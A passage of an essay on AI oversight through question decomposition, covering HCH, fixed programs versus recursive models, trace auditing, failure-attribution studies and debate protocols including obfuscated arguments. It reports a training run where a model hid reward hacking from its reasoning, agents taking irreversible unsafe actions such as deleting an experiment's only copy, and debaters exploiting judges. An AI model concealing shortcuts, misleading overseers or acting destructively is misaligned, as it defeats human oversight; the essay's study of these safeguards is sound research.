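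The restriction is meant to protect the system from attacks. Christiano defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. If one copy of a person has a random lapse, the other copies can outvote it, but voting doesn't stop an attack because the same argument would persuade every copy. Christiano therefore hoped to split questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

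Christiano sketched a way to measure simplicity. Imagine a person who produces questions at random, and let μ(*Q*) be the probability of getting question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

so rarer questions are more complex. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then picks one of the *N* subquestions that would come up in answering it. If subquestion *Q*′ could have come from any of the questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, then

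μ(*Q*′) > Σᵢ μ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*.

The question "When did this event happen?" could come up when asking whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If no single parent question accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of the total probability, where *N* is the number of subquestions, then the subquestion *Q*′ is more probable than any of its parents, and therefore simpler. With 16 subquestions, 2*N* is 32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. A subquestion that only rephrases the original, like the one in the Primer's creatine example, makes no progress by this measure. Christiano was sure that a better definition existed, and the argument shows only how a proof might go.

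Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contained no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but felt unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰ questions. People could test the smaller set for attacks. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about two million a year, so 100 million would take 50 years. The test could be shorter because Christiano expected people who deliberately looked for attacks to find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

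Saunders calculated that sets of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs correspond to between 10 and 38 words of typical English, so under such limits Hugh would see a sentence or two at a time.

Saunders then pointed out that a table could replace this overseer if somebody recorded what the person does with every input in the set. If a tree of such tables couldn't do some task, neither could a tree of low-bandwidth humans. At 30 seconds an entry, 100 million entries would take roughly 500 person-years, which a large company could afford. A table with 10³⁰ entries would be impossible to build, so at that size the argument holds only in principle.

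If inputs are small enough, then, it makes no difference whether the human decides before or after the question arrives. A fixed program with a complete table would behave just like low-bandwidth HCH. If each node reads for a day, no such table is possible, and a splitter has to respond to what it finds. The low-bandwidth argument doesn't apply to existing fixed programs, because they have a handful of rules rather than the millions of entries in the table, and their nodes read whole paragraphs or documents. RLMs are even further from low bandwidth, since their prompt recommends about ten documents per sub-call.

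### What small pieces leave out

Dai's main objection to low-bandwidth oversight was that people know things they can't explain. A translator who learned French from examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. If several people each see only two or three words, nobody applies it, and the translation gets worse.

Christiano credited Dai with the translation example and accepted its conclusion. He proposed to keep splitting anyway and lose some abilities. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano thought this could be acceptable if the overseer remained *universal*, meaning that enough copies working together could still become arbitrarily capable. The system could then learn French from outside sources, including human translators. Using those sources would bring back some of the risk, but Christiano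 hoped to separate that problem from training the system.

Dai didn't think this went far enough, because people may also rely on unspoken knowledge to understand a request and to judge what would help. An overseer who sees only fragments would read instructions too literally and often wouldn't realise that a sentence was ambiguous. Learning these skills from people outside the system runs into the original dilemma, because showing them large amounts of text exposes them to attacks and showing them small amounts doesn't draw out what they know.

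Christiano had some evidence that decomposition works for perception. In three rounds of a game suggested by Geoffrey Irving, two debaters argued about what a picture showed. One debater might say that it showed a cat because the ears were pointed, then that two lines met at 60 degrees, until the disagreement came down to a single pixel that the judge could look at. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post answered that this works only for differences people can put into words. Most people can tell two similar-looking faces apart without being able to say how.

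Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight no longer amounts to having a machine learn to reason from humans, because humans must first work out explicit reasoning for it to learn. Some commenters were less troubled, since people already do mathematics explicitly and often prefer the result to their intuitions. But people can choose when to reason explicitly, while a low-bandwidth overseer always has to.

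The loss affects any system that divides its material, including the book summariser that mistook a dance for a marriage proposal. A developer can keep related material together only by guessing in advance what will be related. A model that chooses its own pieces can look at the material before dividing it, an advantage here that it shares with high-bandwidth HCH. It also shares high-bandwidth HCH's weakness, because any long document that a node reads may contain something that misleads the node.

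Another commenter suggested combining the two kinds of oversight by having a moderately large high-bandwidth tree write the rules for a low-bandwidth one. A tree of that size might be safe enough to do this even if a much larger one would not be. Automated workflow search has the same structure, since a model explores freely and then produces a fixed program. The objection to the commenter's proposal also applies to workflow search. If something had already corrupted the tree that wrote the rules, the rules could contain the attack, and people checking them might fall for it.

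### A trial with unlabelled arms

Suppose a paper reports a trial of magnesium for leg cramps. It labels the two groups A and B, doesn't specify what either received, and never uses the word "placebo". Only a supplement lists the contents of the sachets, with magnesium citrate in A and maltodextrin, a starchy powder, in B. A user asks whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was.

In HCH, the exchange might go like this:

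1. Hugh asks what each group received. The reply is that the paper doesn't say, but that a footnote mentions a supplement listing the contents of the sachets.
2. He asks what the supplement lists, and learns about the magnesium and the maltodextrin.
3. He asks whether maltodextrin could affect cramps, and whether the sachets looked and tasted alike.
4. He answers that the placebo was maltodextrin, and mentions any doubt about the taste.

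Hugh had no reason to ask about the supplement until he saw the first reply. But he and his copies can only work with the material they have. If nobody supplied the supplement, consulting more copies wouldn't help, and Hugh should say that the paper doesn't settle the question.

Ought's placebo recipe would probably give the wrong answer if it received only the paper. The trial-arms branch would find groups A and B, describe both as taking a sachet every evening, and have no basis for calling either one a placebo. The other branch would find no paragraph indicating a placebo, and the developers' rule turns that result into "no". The recipe would stop at that answer, whereas Hugh would have kept looking.

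The result might have been different if the developer had included supplements in the input. The recipe checks every paragraph, so a model that knew maltodextrin was inactive might recognise the placebo from the list. The recipe's success so far depends on whether someone thought of supplements beforehand. After seeing this failure, a developer could add a step that fetches supplements, which would help with every later trial. In iterated decomposition, a person responds to a particular question, but the improvement comes too late for the user who asked it.

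An RLM with both files would probably begin by searching for "placebo" and find nothing. In a good run, it would then search for "sachet" or "group B", find the list, and have a sub-call read it, following nearly the same path as Hugh. In a bad run, the model would take the empty search as proof that there was no placebo. It might also answer from memory and report lactose, a common ingredient of dummy pills. GPT-5's guess about the Filipino stew led it to the right document, but here the model might guess instead of searching further. Alizadeh and colleagues' gains from choosing among eight runs suggest that the same model could easily produce either kind of run.

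So of the two, only the RLM could follow Hugh's path on a trial its developer hadn't anticipated, but it is also less predictable. Hugh keeps going because he wants to know whether group B received anything. The RLM may or may not do the same, depending on its instructions and training.

### A model trained to split as people do

A third kind of system could come closer to HCH than either of these. Developers would record people as they answered questions by splitting them, and train a model to predict each person's next move. At every point, the move is either another subquestion or a final answer. If *q* is the question, *h*ₜ is the exchange so far and *a*ₜ is what the person did next, training would maximise

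Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *h*ₜ).

When the system runs, this model would sit at every node and choose each subquestion after seeing the question and the earlier replies. It would learn from what people asked, with no reward for the final score to encourage it to split questions differently. The model wouldn't be human, but Christiano's definition requires only that the machine Hugh consults answer as Hugh would. Christiano's version of HCH built on a prediction algorithm is almost exactly this system.

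None of the models described so far qualifies. OpenAI's 2018 model imitated a script, and RLM-27B learned from runs guided by another model's programs. OpenAI's book summariser learned from people, but they did not teach it how to split up a book. The summariser is closer to another of Christiano's variants, in which each node tries to produce the answer that a human would rate most highly after consulting similar nodes.

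The model would also have to keep splitting questions when people use it. Models produced by iterated amplification don't have to do this, and the FAQ notes that the process most closely resembles HCH while copies of the model are working on parts of a task.

The choice of people to imitate matters a great deal, because Christiano's hope for HCH assumed a prudent and wise human. Even a perfect copy of a careless person would be no use. Saunders's manual suggests a way to choose. Developers could record people who had studied instructions for safe splitting, and the model would learn both the instructions and the judgement people use when the instructions don't cover a case. This would partly answer Dai's objection, because the team wouldn't have to write down everything its people know.

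Performance is the main argument against building such a system. Christiano's intuition was that a version of HCH made from predictions probably couldn't match the ability of the predictor inside it. Developers would then be tempted to train the model further on results. Each round could raise the score while moving the splits away from what a person would choose, as happened to the roles in Cao and colleagues' pipelines.

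Correct final answers wouldn't show that the imitation was faithful, since a model can reach them through splits that no person would use. A few human-looking traces wouldn't show it either, because an RLM can produce them by copying the human-written sample code in its prompt.

Comparing the model with people on questions absent from its training would give better evidence. There can be several good ways to split a question, so the comparison needs a baseline. If the same person, asked again a month later, chose an equivalent next step 70% of the time, we could not reasonably ask the model to match that person more often than that. Judges who didn't know which steps came from the model could decide which steps were equivalent.

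The comparison should include questions from deep inside the model's own trees. People rarely write such questions, so the training records may not cover them. A model that departs from what a person would do at one node in a hundred will do so about ten times in a tree of a thousand nodes. Researchers could stop runs at random nodes, have a person take over, and see whether the final answers change more than they do when one person replaces another. ICE already lets a person take over from the model in a recipe, so this test needs little new software.

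Researchers could also alter a reply and see whether the next question changes. In the magnesium trial, if the first reply had said that group B took maltodextrin, a person would no longer ask about the supplement. A faithful imitator should also drop that question, and ask it again when researchers restore the original reply.

Cases where imitation lowers the score would be the most informative. The researchers could plant a shortcut, such as a file containing the expected answer, that the people in the records had consistently declined to use. An imitator should not use it, even when doing so would raise the score.

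## What an overseer can check before, during and after a run

A system that closely resembles HCH can still give people little protection if nobody can tell when one of its nodes has gone wrong. Whether they can tell depends on who chose the decomposition, what text each call receives, and what the program records.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded that a person supervising an AI system needs *causal power* over the system or its effects, *epistemic access* (knowing enough about the situation to see what to do), self-control and fitting intentions to reduce the system's risks. A stop button that doesn't work provides no causal power, and they call such choices "pseudo-options".

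For a system that splits questions, epistemic access requires four abilities, and causal power adds a fifth. The overseer should be able to:

- know before the run what steps the system will take
- read what each step received and what it returned
- tell whether a step affected the answer
- check enough of the steps
- intervene while it still makes a difference.

A badly designed job can undermine an overseer's self-control and intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that anyone's mind would wander. Reading a thousand nearly identical replies could have the same effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends making the work motivating and satisfying.

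In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during a run, from oversight, which mostly reviews what has already happened. Oversight can prevent a failure only if someone also has a means of control. They add that a second reviewer may catch a mistake the first overlooked, but more reviewers don't help if none of them understands the system well enough to recognise the mistake.

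### The structure before the run

An auditor can read a fixed program before anyone uses it. The code shows the possible steps, their order, what text goes into each, and sometimes the exact number of calls. The auditor can also test the program on sample questions, but can't know in advance what the model will reply in later runs. If an optimiser has rewritten the prompts, the auditor has to read the new versions.

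Before an RLM runs, the auditor can read the system prompt and the limits on depth, rounds and sub-calls, but can't read the decomposition because the model hasn't chosen it yet. Manheim and Homewood argue that without a person watching in real time, control requires someone to define beforehand what the system may do. The usual limits on an RLM restrict how much it does without specifying what it may do. Zhang and colleagues write in the RLM paper that the best ways to implement guardrails remain "highly underexplored".

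Restricting what the calls can access would help more. A sub-call that only receives and returns text can give a wrong answer, but it can't delete a file. The root model's code can delete files unless the developer runs it in a closed environment without access to anything valuable. An auditor can check these restrictions before the run without knowing how the model will split the task.

### What the record must contain

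Both kinds of system can record every call. To judge a reply, an overseer also needs the exact input, which ICE's trace viewer shows. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the input matters, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked the step where each failure became inevitable and the agent or component responsible. A model with tools for searching the record then tried to identify both.

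| What the record contained | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Without a record of a call's inputs, a reader can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or never received the information it needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues also examined an older collection of 184 failures that recorded only outputs. They judged that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of those failures.

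The second row of the table suggests that knowing the structure helps people find mistakes as well as anticipate them. The developer of a fixed program can supply one description that covers every run. For an RLM, the overseer also needs the code that the model wrote during the run being checked.

An RLM's record has to distinguish the text the session stored from the shortened output the root model received. Otherwise, an overseer who reads the full stored text might conclude that the model ignored a sentence it never received.

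### Whether a step affected the answer

A model can write out sensible reasoning and still base its answer on something else. Separate calls make this harder. In a single chain of reasoning, the model writes each step *r*ₜ with the whole question *q* and all the earlier steps available:

*r*ₜ = M(*q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁).

A sub-call that receives only the subquestion *s* returns

*a* = M(*s*).

Apart from the model's training and chance, only *s* can influence *a*. Suppose a user asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that the answer is probably no. In a single chain, that hint can influence every step without the model mentioning it. A sub-call that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" has no access to the hint. The hint could still affect which subquestions the model writes and how it uses the replies.

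Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods:

- In *chain of thought*, the model reasoned step by step in one call.
- In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it wrote subquestions and answered them, still in one call.
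- In *factored decomposition*, it wrote subquestions, and a separate call answered each one. The model could then revise the remaining subquestions using the replies. A final call received the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

To see whether the written reasoning mattered, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after it, then checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

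| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Most of the increase in the second row came from writing subquestions at all, since the figure was already 28.7% in a single call. Separate calls made the larger difference when the user suggested a wrong answer, but their accuracy was about four points lower than that of chain of thought. In a third test, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its answer, and this barely affected any of the three methods.

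The second row is an imperfect measure of honesty, because a model that noticed the inserted mistake and worked around it would keep its answer, and the test would count this as ignoring the reasoning.

In this experiment, the developers fixed the stages, and the model chose the subquestions after seeing each question. The benefit of separate calls therefore doesn't depend on a developer choosing the subquestions. A fixed program can guarantee that the calls are kept separate in every run, but an RLM may copy the user's whole message into each sub-call, so the overseer has to check the inputs.

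The final call is a weak point because it also receives the original question and can answer it without using the replies. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary code combine the replies. Some RLM runs also end with code combining the replies. An overseer can then change one reply, rerun the code and see whether the answer changes. If the root model writes the final answer itself, the overseer has to rerun the model too, perhaps several times, to separate the effect of the reply from chance.

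Newer work applies similar tests to whole agent runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues let a model restart a failed run from a suspected step and try a correction, which raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures with known causes, built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed.

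Separate calls don't guarantee that a model will use what it receives. For example, after training on final answers, Cao and colleagues' yes-or-no pipeline relied much less on the passages it was given.

### How many calls to read

An overseer can read all seven calls of a small recipe, but probably not all the calls of a run that makes 1,000. If exactly one of those 1,000 calls is bad and the overseer reads 50 at random, the chance of reading the bad one is 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the overseer would have to read 950.

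More generally, if *b* of *N* calls are bad and the overseer reads *n*, the chance of including at least one bad call is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *b*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*m*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *m*. With 20 bad calls in 1,000, a sample of 50 includes at least one about 65% of the time. With 100 bad calls, it does so more than 99% of the time. The overseer also has to recognise the problem. Someone who recognises a third of bad calls would catch a single one less than 2% of the time.

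Sampling works well on fixed programs because they use a few prompts many times. Say a program makes about 500 calls with each of two prompts. If bad wording in one prompt spoils a fifth of its calls, about 100 calls are bad, and a random sample of 50 calls from the run will almost certainly include some of them. But the sample would miss a step that runs only once, such as the call that combines the replies, 95% of the time. The overseer should read that step in every run and sample from the rest.

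An RLM also often uses the same prompt for many calls. If the root model writes a loop that sends 1,000 entries to sub-calls, every sub-call gets the same instructions. The overseer can read the loop once and then sample the replies, as with a fixed program, so the fixed program's advantage mostly disappears within a single run.

Over many runs, the fixed program is still easier to check. Reading 50 calls from each of 20 runs gives 1,000 observations of the same few prompts, whereas an RLM may write different instructions each time. Deeper recursion makes checking harder still, because at depth 2 each of the 1,000 sub-calls can write its own program, and the overseer may have 1,000 short programs to read. Limiting the depth to 1 avoids this, though it lowered GPT-5's accuracy somewhat on OOLONG-Pairs.

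In either kind of system, checking a random sample of calls is likely to miss a rare problem, such as one misleading document among a thousand. The overseer could instead check the calls whose answers change when the program repeats them, or those whose answers most affect the result.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

An overseer can also increase coverage by having a model read every step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Who&When, the collection of 184 failures that recorded only outputs. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the *decisive error* in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements.

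GPT-4o then searched for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying agents, and reading one step at a time usually worked best for identifying steps.

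Who&When includes runs from a hand-built system and from automatically generated ones, but the runs differ too much in length for a clean comparison of developer-written and model-chosen splits. Runs of the generated systems had at most ten steps, while the hand-built system's had up to 130. When GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task and checked each run step by step, it found 25.5% of the faulty steps in the generated systems and 7.0% in the hand-built one. Random guessing would have found 19.1% and 4.2%.

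Both designs use model-chosen splits to some extent. In Magentic-One, the hand-built system, developers chose the agents and their roles, but a model called the orchestrator decides during the run what each agent should do. In the generated systems, an algorithm also assembled a new team for each task. When the records were complete and closer in length, Chen, Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two designs, with step accuracies of 30.8% for Magentic-One and 30.6% for the generated teams.

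Later methods have improved on the first results but still miss most faulty steps. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step reading found the exact faulty step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in about 60%. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a new method to raise the best score on 1,140 long failed runs from 13.2% to 24.1%. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 34.1% across seven datasets. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that length makes the task harder, with models' accuracy at locating the first error falling by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs.

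*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, could find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on human labels did better than all six, so lack of training for this task explains part of the poor performance. Newer models may also do better.

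These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies define the faulty step differently. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the checker, since the system could still have recovered. Rahman and colleagues would mark the invented fact, if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. An overseer of an HCH-like tree would probably want to know about both errors.

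Most of these tests also start from runs that researchers already know have failed, information an ordinary overseer doesn't have. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs ended with a step that looked correct by itself. The models they tested as judges either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the judge didn't know the right answer to the task, as is usual for the questions that interested Ought.

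Judgements that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when added up over many runs. All three methods in the original Who&When study often identified the wrong agent as the cause of failure in a single Magentic-One run, but each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. Adding up judgements this way requires parts that recur from run to run. Every fixed program has such parts, but an RLM may have only a root model and a changing set of sub-calls.

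### Training on what overseers read

If a trace shows a model taking a shortcut, developers may want to penalise that behaviour in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a problem Google found with this approach. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

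*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that penalized the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

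The same could happen to any decomposition if developers train a model, or optimise its prompts, to make the trace look better. Developers can reduce this risk by using some checks only to detect problems and keeping the results out of training.

Separate calls give some protection against unreported reasoning, because the text passed between them must contain the information the next call needs. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning without lowering its score, but if it leaves the relevant paragraph out of a sub-call's input, the sub-call can't base its answer on that paragraph. Unreported reasoning can still happen within each call, and longer tasks leave more room for it.

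### Intervening in time

An overseer who reads a trace after a run can correct the answer but can't undo everything the agent did. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, yet the run still counted as a success. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A simple keyword search missed 77% of these actions.

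The developer of a fixed program knows where such actions can occur and can require a person's permission there. The developer can also fix a faulty step for every later run. An overseer can stop an RLM, restrict its access or change its prompt, but the next run may split the task differently and make a new mistake. In either system, the overseer has to understand an action quickly enough to stop it. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can usefully supervise code changes to complex systems in real time, since even the developers often don't understand the effects.

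### Approving a plan before it runs

In some systems, a model writes the plan and a person could approve it before the run. The overseer would then see the structure in advance, even if no developer had anticipated the question. Claude Code's dynamic workflows suit this approach because the model finishes each script before any subagent starts.

Approving a program before it runs works less well for RLMs. Zhang and colleagues contrast RLMs with DisCIPL, in which a model writes its whole program in one step and can't recover from mistakes in it. An RLM can recover by writing more code, so approving its first piece of code gives an overseer little assurance about the rest. Asking for approval after every round could interrupt the overseer dozens of times. A compromise would be to ask again only before the model starts a large new batch of calls or takes an action it can't reverse.

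Researchers don't appear to have tested directly whether people who approve such plans catch the bad ones, though indirect evidence suggests that plans are worth checking. Rahman and colleagues found that in 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning, and that the most common single mistake was a strategy that couldn't solve the task. In Magentic-One, Chen, Wang and colleagues' judge identified only 8% of the decisive errors made in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those made in the last third. A check before the run would come at the stage where later review works worst. Zhang and colleagues' hints for GPT-5.2 also show that people can know something useful about how to split a task, although these people gave advice rather than approving individual plans.

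Other evidence suggests that approving a plan would miss many problems. Early mistakes may be hard to find later because they looked reasonable at the time, and they would look reasonable to the person approving the plan too. In about 43% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' study, no single mistake was decisive and the failure built up gradually. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space, so they probably wouldn't have appeared in an initial plan.

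People may also approve whatever they see. Manheim and Homewood warn about systems that include a person only as a formality, and after seeing Gemini's answers, Shi and colleagues' raters did worse on the questions Gemini had got wrong. A fair test would mix flawed plans with sound ones and count how many of each kind reviewers approved. It should also let reviewers edit a plan or ask for another, because a person who can only approve the plan or abandon the task has something close to a pseudo-option.

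## Whether a chosen split can hide an error

Checking each step protects people from a wrong answer only if at least one step looks wrong. Suppose a reviewer reads an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold, and judges each one 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of holding. But if the reviewer knows that exactly one step is wrong and has no idea which, each step is still 99% likely to be right, even though the argument certainly fails.

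*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls an argument *obfuscated* if its conclusion is false, a few of its many steps are flawed, and nobody involved can find the flawed steps. If a model chooses how to split a question, it might choose a split that produces such an argument.

### Debates between people

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. As in the game about the cat picture, the debaters repeatedly split the dispute into smaller claims and choose one to argue about, until they reach one the judge can settle. The researchers hoped that an honest debater would steer the debate towards the flaw, so that the judge would have to check only one small claim in a very large tree of claims.

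Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters won at first by being evasive or using ambiguous words, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build one roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be false.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
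3. Check that the subclaim would support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Do the same for the new claims.

If the answer is wrong, then either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer, and the honest debater doesn't know which to attack. A debater who has to guess between two branches at each of ten levels will reach the flaw about once in 1,000 attempts.

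Factoring gives a cleaner example. Fast tests can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They worried more about their physics questions, where honest arguments looked much like this one. One honest argument already had about 30 nodes with less than half of its tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the leaves to side with the honest debater.

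As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They support this with worked examples, not a count of how often judges were fooled. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

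### Whether the danger depends on who splits the question

The case against letting a model choose the split has four premises:

- Some wrong answers can be supported by steps that each look sound.
- A model that has the question in front of it can find such a split.
- Something makes the model likely to use it.
- A developer who wrote the split beforehand could not have fitted it to the error.

The physics debates and the factoring example support the claim that, for at least some questions, there are splits that can hide an error. It is less clear whether a model could find such a split for any question. In 2025, Barnes still thought the five-step method might fail for many claims, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

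Training can favor a split that hides an error even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose reviewers approve or reject a model's runs, and two ways of splitting a question lead to the same wrong answer. If reviewers notice the error 80% of the time with one split and 5% of the time with the other, they approve the first in 20% of runs and the second in 95%. Training on their approval then rewards the more confusing split almost five times as often, even if neither the model nor the reviewers know that the answer is wrong.

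Some evidence of this kind of pressure comes from an experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper also cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback, so an opponent may help.

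A reliable answer key removes most of this pressure, because a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing its steps are. Selecting by a final score can still make steps drift from their stated jobs, as it did in DSPy pipelines. Developers have mostly trained recursive models on tasks with checkable answers, so training has probably done little to make the models' splits persuasive in this way. The risk is greater for the questions that interested Ought, where approval may be the only score available.

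A developer-written split can hide an error even though the developer can't fit it to a question that hasn't arrived yet. In the factoring example, a fixed program could divide the possible smaller factors into 1,000 equal ranges, have a model look for a factor in each, and conclude that the number is prime if every reply is "none". If the number is the product of two primes, 999 of those replies are correct. The other is wrong because the range is too large to search, and an overseer who reads only a sample of the replies will probably miss it.

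A human-written split can also move the error into a leaf. A model that has to judge whether a study is reliable may write a long argument that contains a flaw. The error may also come from a question the developer never thought to include. Ought's placebo recipe could go wrong on the magnesium trial even if every step is done correctly, because no step checks for a supplement.

A fixed program prevents a split from being tailored to one wrong answer, and its mistakes recur, which gives developers more chances to find them. But it doesn't prevent obfuscation, which depends more on how many sub-answers have to be wrong before the final answer changes.

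### Prover-estimator debate

In the original form of debate, an honest debater had to know which subclaim to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed this requirement by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
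3. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. Alice scores points if Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard. The later levels carry more points.

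Suppose Alice presents the 100-step argument with one false step, and neither she nor Bob knows which step it is. Bob can estimate that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be false. This implies that her conclusion is false, even though he rates every step 99% likely to be true. To score well, Alice would have to pick out the false step, where Bob's 99% is badly wrong, and she can't. The step she picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only one percentage point.

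A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument. Alice would be right about all 100 steps and still find him off by only one point on each. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both arguments.

Honest provers therefore need *stable* splits. Start from the correct sub-answers, and let each one change with probability at most ε. The changes may be linked in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

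P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps holding, changing one step at random gives ε = 1/100 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Suppose instead the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of the studies do. Reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

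Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her splits are ρ-stable, she can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average score to about

(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1).

Bob's strategy works even when Alice's splits are unstable, so honest answers score best on average. If stable splits exist for nearly all questions, and training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly.

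These are strong conditions. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it needs the true answers to construct him. The bound on his computation also grows as 2^(3*q*) with the number of subclaims, *q*, which rules out 100 subclaims at once. Splitting the 100 steps in two at each of seven levels would make Bob's task manageable, but each split has ρ = 2, and over seven levels these multiply to 128, so the argument stays just as fragile. Bob must also have roughly Alice's abilities. Irving accepted in the 2025 discussion that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

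An earlier version of the theorem had an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given here.

Barnes admired the proof but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. The result doesn't cover the examples from 2020 or any other argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer checks. That wouldn't help with long non-mathematical arguments in which every step matters.

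### Measuring how fragile a split is

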